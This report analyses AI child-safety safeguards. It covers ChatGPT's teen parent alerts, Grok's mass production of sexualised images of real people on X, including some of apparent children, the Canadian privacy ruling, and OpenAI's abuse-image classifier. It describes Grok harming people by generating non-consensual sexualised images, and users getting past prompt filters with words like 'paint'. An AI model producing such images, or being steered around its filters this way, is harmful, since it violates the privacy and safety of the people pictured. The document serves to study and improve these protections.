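Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that in another part of the test, 450 prompts produced two alerts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

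The ratio of two alerts to 251 serious prompts overstates the problem, because parents would not want an alert for every prompt. The 12 new accounts, none of which produced an alert, are more informative. If alerts normally reached parents in even 30% of such conversations, the chance of getting none would be about 1.4%.

OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. The company checks that an adult is the teenager's parent, which can take several hours, and says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the link is active. The checks are sensible, since an alert about a child's mental health could do great harm if it went to the wrong person. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because "several hours" could mean more than three.

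The linking delay can't explain all the missing alerts. The accounts that produced the two alerts must have finished linking, yet they produced no more as the testers continued with sensitive conversations. OpenAI may have chosen not to send repeated alerts. If so, a parent who dealt with the first one could wrongly assume that the danger had passed because no more came.

The institute received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and it infers that the system relies more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. If that is right, a teenager who makes an explicit statement on the first day may not trigger an alert, which is the main weakness of account-level scoring. But the older accounts had probably also been linked for longer, so OpenAI's explanation is also consistent with this pattern. A better test would be to link some accounts, use them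 only for homework questions for weeks, and then send an explicit message. OpenAI could also check its records for the test accounts and say whether its software missed the conversations or flagged them without sending an alert.

Alerts were already slow before the launch. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that when Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took from 24 hours to more than 48, and some never came. The promised alert within an hour would be a major improvement, but if staff have to approve each one, it depends on a review team that Pulitzer Center has described as unable to keep up.

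ChatGPT's own replies did better than the alerts. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but failed to refer the teenager to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. OpenAI countered that its own, larger data showed an increase in the hotline information shown to users under 18 during the period. Both claims can be true, because referrals may rise if ChatGPT catches more cases, if more teenagers are in distress, or if it shows hotlines to more people who don't need them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT makes a referral when one is warranted.

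More sensitive alerts would produce more false alerts. If the system wrongly alerted the parents of 0.1% of teenagers each week, about 5% of families would get at least one false alert in a year. Some of those teenagers would lose their privacy needlessly, and others might stop confiding in anyone. It therefore makes sense to send an alert after a single explicit statement of intent, but to require a pattern over time when the signs are ambiguous.

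Alerts also can't protect teenagers whom OpenAI takes for adults. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how someone uses ChatGPT, and told Fried that this can take up to two weeks. The institute's test accounts, which were registered as adults, never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI says it chooses not to rely on a stated age alone and gives users some extra protection while it decides. That is a reasonable way to choose which version of ChatGPT someone gets, but a user who claims to be 13 and talks about suicide shouldn't have to wait two weeks for the safeguards OpenAI designed for children.

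## Monitoring images, from Grok's sexualised pictures to OpenAI's abuse classifier

A single image can harm someone as soon as it appears online. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, an AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs X.

The feature had grown in stages, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). From about April 2025, anyone on X could tag the @Grok account in a thread and tell it to edit a picture, and the edited version appeared in the same thread. In July, xAI switched to a model that kept people's faces more recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's.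 The button led to Grok's website, where the user could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. Neither route required the consent of the person pictured.

Use of the feature rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

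### Estimating the number from a sample

Because @Grok's posts were public, outsiders could count and classify them. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, got the total number of posts from a company that collects posts on X. They then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find images of women and the other to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

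The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. The CCDH applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

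The sample is so large that the 65% has a sampling error of only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. A tool that wrongly added one in 1,000 of the other images to this group would also add about 20 false positives to the count, unless people checked each one.

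The larger estimate depends far more on how the CCDH defined "sexualised" than on chance. It counted an image if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An innocent beach picture could therefore count. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, so the two estimates don't really conflict. Particle News' *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images* adds that the CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some of the 3 million may show people who, like Musk, were happy to appear in a bikini. If only a tenth showed real people who hadn't agreed, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

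The companies' own figures were much less informative. X Corp. told the commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for Grok's separate app and website. Outsiders can't produce one either, because images made there stay private unless the user shares a link. xAI could classify a random sample of outputs under a written definition, as the CCDH did.

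Outside monitoring also depends on access that a platform can obstruct. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into sexualised images by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### Fingerprints and classifiers

xAI already had filters in December. It told the commissioner that it screened requests and outputs, partly with classifiers that looked for key words such as "child", and that it compared images with lists of known child sexual abuse material.

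This is hash matching, which OpenAI also uses in its checks for violence. Software reduces an image to a short code, called a fingerprint, and compares it with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already identified as abusive. A company can therefore check uploads without keeping a collection of illegal images. Common versions tolerate small changes to a picture. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits and two fingerprints match if they differ in at most 31 of them. Shrinking a picture might change a few bits, whereas two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128, because each bit has a roughly even chance of differing. False matches are therefore very rare, even among billions of harmless images.

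But a new image has no fingerprint on any list, and Grok created a new picture for each request, so the lists were almost no help. Some lists now include AI-generated abuse images, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, but somebody still has to find each image before adding it. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes new rules from the UK's communications regulator that extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. This should slow the spread of old material on those sites, but it can't stop an image the first time someone posts it.

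A classifier can catch new images because it estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse by analysing the picture itself. But it makes more mistakes than hash matching, so people need to check the images it flags. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes using both methods, with a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn looking for new material among uploads.

An image generator can apply such checks at three points:

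| What the check examines | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request | An openly abusive instruction, before the model does any work | Harmless-sounding wording |
| The uploaded picture | Known abuse images, by fingerprint, and new ones, by classifier | An ordinary photo that the user wants to sexualise |
| The output | A sexualised picture, whatever the wording of the request | Whether the person is real or has consented |

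Checks on the request and the uploaded photo were weak defences in Grok's case. Users got around the request check with innocuous words such as "paint", and many of the uploaded photos were ordinary. The output was the best place to catch the problem, but a check on the output alone can't tell whether a person in swimwear is real or invented. Comparing the output with the uploaded photo would help. If the upload shows a real person and the output shows the same person with fewer clothes on, the software can block the output without interpreting the request. The comparison wouldn't show whether the person had consented, so xAI would have to refuse some harmless edits too.

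### What xAI changed

X Corp. and xAI say they began investigating on 28 December. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 8 January xAI blocked the account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and restricted its image generation to paying users. xAI says it applied the same block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January.

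The block was incomplete. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. On X, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Many existing images remained online. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the CCDH's 101 images of children were still public on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended.

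Even so, the changes seem to have had a large effect on X. The commissioner's report cites a study by another nonprofit, AI Forensics, of more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. Grok was also posting far fewer images by then, so the number of such images must have fallen even more steeply than the share.

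X Corp. claimed only that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The commissioner objected that X Corp. hadn't given the starting number. The figure is also hard to interpret because the companies refined their classifiers and tightened their guidelines during the same weeks. If the later count included images they would previously have missed or allowed, the true fall was larger than half.

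### What the privacy commissioner found

In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that both companies had broken PIPEDA, the federal privacy law. A fake picture of an identifiable person still counts as that person's personal information. The companies needed express consent to make sexualised pictures, because such images are sensitive, can do serious harm, and are not what people expect when they post a holiday photo.

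Neither company had a process for obtaining consent. They argued that users bear "primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool and offered it as part of a business. Users choose the photo and write the request, but only the companies can check the output before it appears.

The commissioner also criticised how the companies had assessed the risks. X Corp. didn't update its privacy assessment to cover the July 2025 model until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered just another way to reach existing services. The commissioner replied, rightly, that a picture posted in a public thread does different harm from one that only the user sees. In its assessment, xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and had not considered that many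 people might try it at once. The commissioner also found the response too slow, because the main technical changes came more than ten days after the companies began investigating.

The commissioner recommended suspending the image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, and Dufresne says "I can't force them to do it" in BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). But they agreed to monitor proactively for sexualised deepfakes and to provide an annual independent audit, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. In June the commissioner still considered the complaint unresolved, because the companies had described their new safeguards but not shown that they worked. The audits could supply that evidence, including for the app and website.

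### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material, with a model card describing how the company built and tested it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that approved organisations can use the classifier for free, and that it has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material, helped train and evaluate the classifier.

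On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flags *F* images and *T* of them are abusive, its precision is *T*/*F*. The new one finds the same *T* among 0.52*F* flags, so its precision is higher by a factor of

(*T* / 0.52*F*) / (*T* / *F*) = 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9.

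This agrees with OpenAI's statement that the flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. But the ratio doesn't reveal either tool's actual precision, which makes a big difference to reviewers:

| Precision of the old tool | Precision of the new one | False alarms for every 10,000 images the old tool flagged |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 19% | 9,000 → 4,200 |
| 50% | 96% | 5,000 → 200 |

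Nor does finding about the same number of abusive images show how many both tools miss.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and Newsroom America reports one result from each. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes a video tool, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

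The first figure is precision for only the classifier's highest-confidence flags. The second depends on invideo AI's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier, and the third is recall for one kind of image. Another company can't predict its own precision from these figures, because abuse images may be much rarer among its uploads.

In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that, according to the model card, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed about 38.7% of the images of Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If live images resemble the test images, abuse of Black children is considerably more likely to go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold would reduce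 these misses only by raising more false alarms, so OpenAI needs to find the cause.

Nobody can compare OpenAI's classifier with its competitors, because their makers publish no such figures. ROOST, a nonprofit, has built the classifier into its free reviewing software. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls OpenAI's model card the first for a classifier of this kind. According to the card, the classifier's results are weaker for the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video.

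Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The CCDH could collect 20,000 of Grok's posts, but an independent researcher can't simply build a test set of child abuse images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI calls for a shared independent benchmark in its model card, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate these tools are.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

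OpenAI reports the abuse material it finds to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. Its totals for the first half of each year have risen sharply:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports to NCMEC | 75,027 | 126,597 | +69% |
| Pieces of content reported | 74,559 | 126,226 | +69% |

OpenAI says in its 2025 figures that it may report the same user or image several times, and that it files extra reports when it has more information about a serious case. These numbers therefore don't count individual offenders or different images. They also don't show how often OpenAI's models produced abusive images, since the company reports images that users upload too.

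The number of reports is the product of four things:

reports = users × abusive incidents per user × share of incidents that OpenAI finds and reports × reports per incident.

A rise in any of them raises the total. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If it averaged 850 million in the first half of 2026, that growth would explain the whole increase, with no change in behaviour or detection. If the number of users stayed constant, an improvement in detection from 50% of incidents to 85% would also explain it, as would a 70% rise in abuse per user. It isn't possible to tell from the totals which of these happened, and more than one probably did.

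For the same reason, a low count may only mean that a company isn't looking. ROOST notes that a few companies file the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of others report little or nothing. It expects totals to rise as more organisations get good tools, even if abuse doesn't increase. OpenAI's new classifier shouldn't raise the company's own count much, since it finds about as many abusive images as the old one. But reviewers have half as many flags to read, so they may get through more of the real cases.

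Another change could lower OpenAI's count by deterring people from looking for abusive material. ChatGPT now interrupts those who try, warns them of the consequences and pauses their access for 24 hours.

OpenAI could make its totals more useful by publishing the number of different users it reported and separating fingerprint matches from new images. It could also publish the number of uploads per million that match a fixed list of fingerprints. Neither user growth nor a better classifier would affect that rate, so a sudden rise would be fairly good evidence that people were uploading more of the listed images. The rate would not cover newly made images, and it might fall gradually as the old ones became less common.
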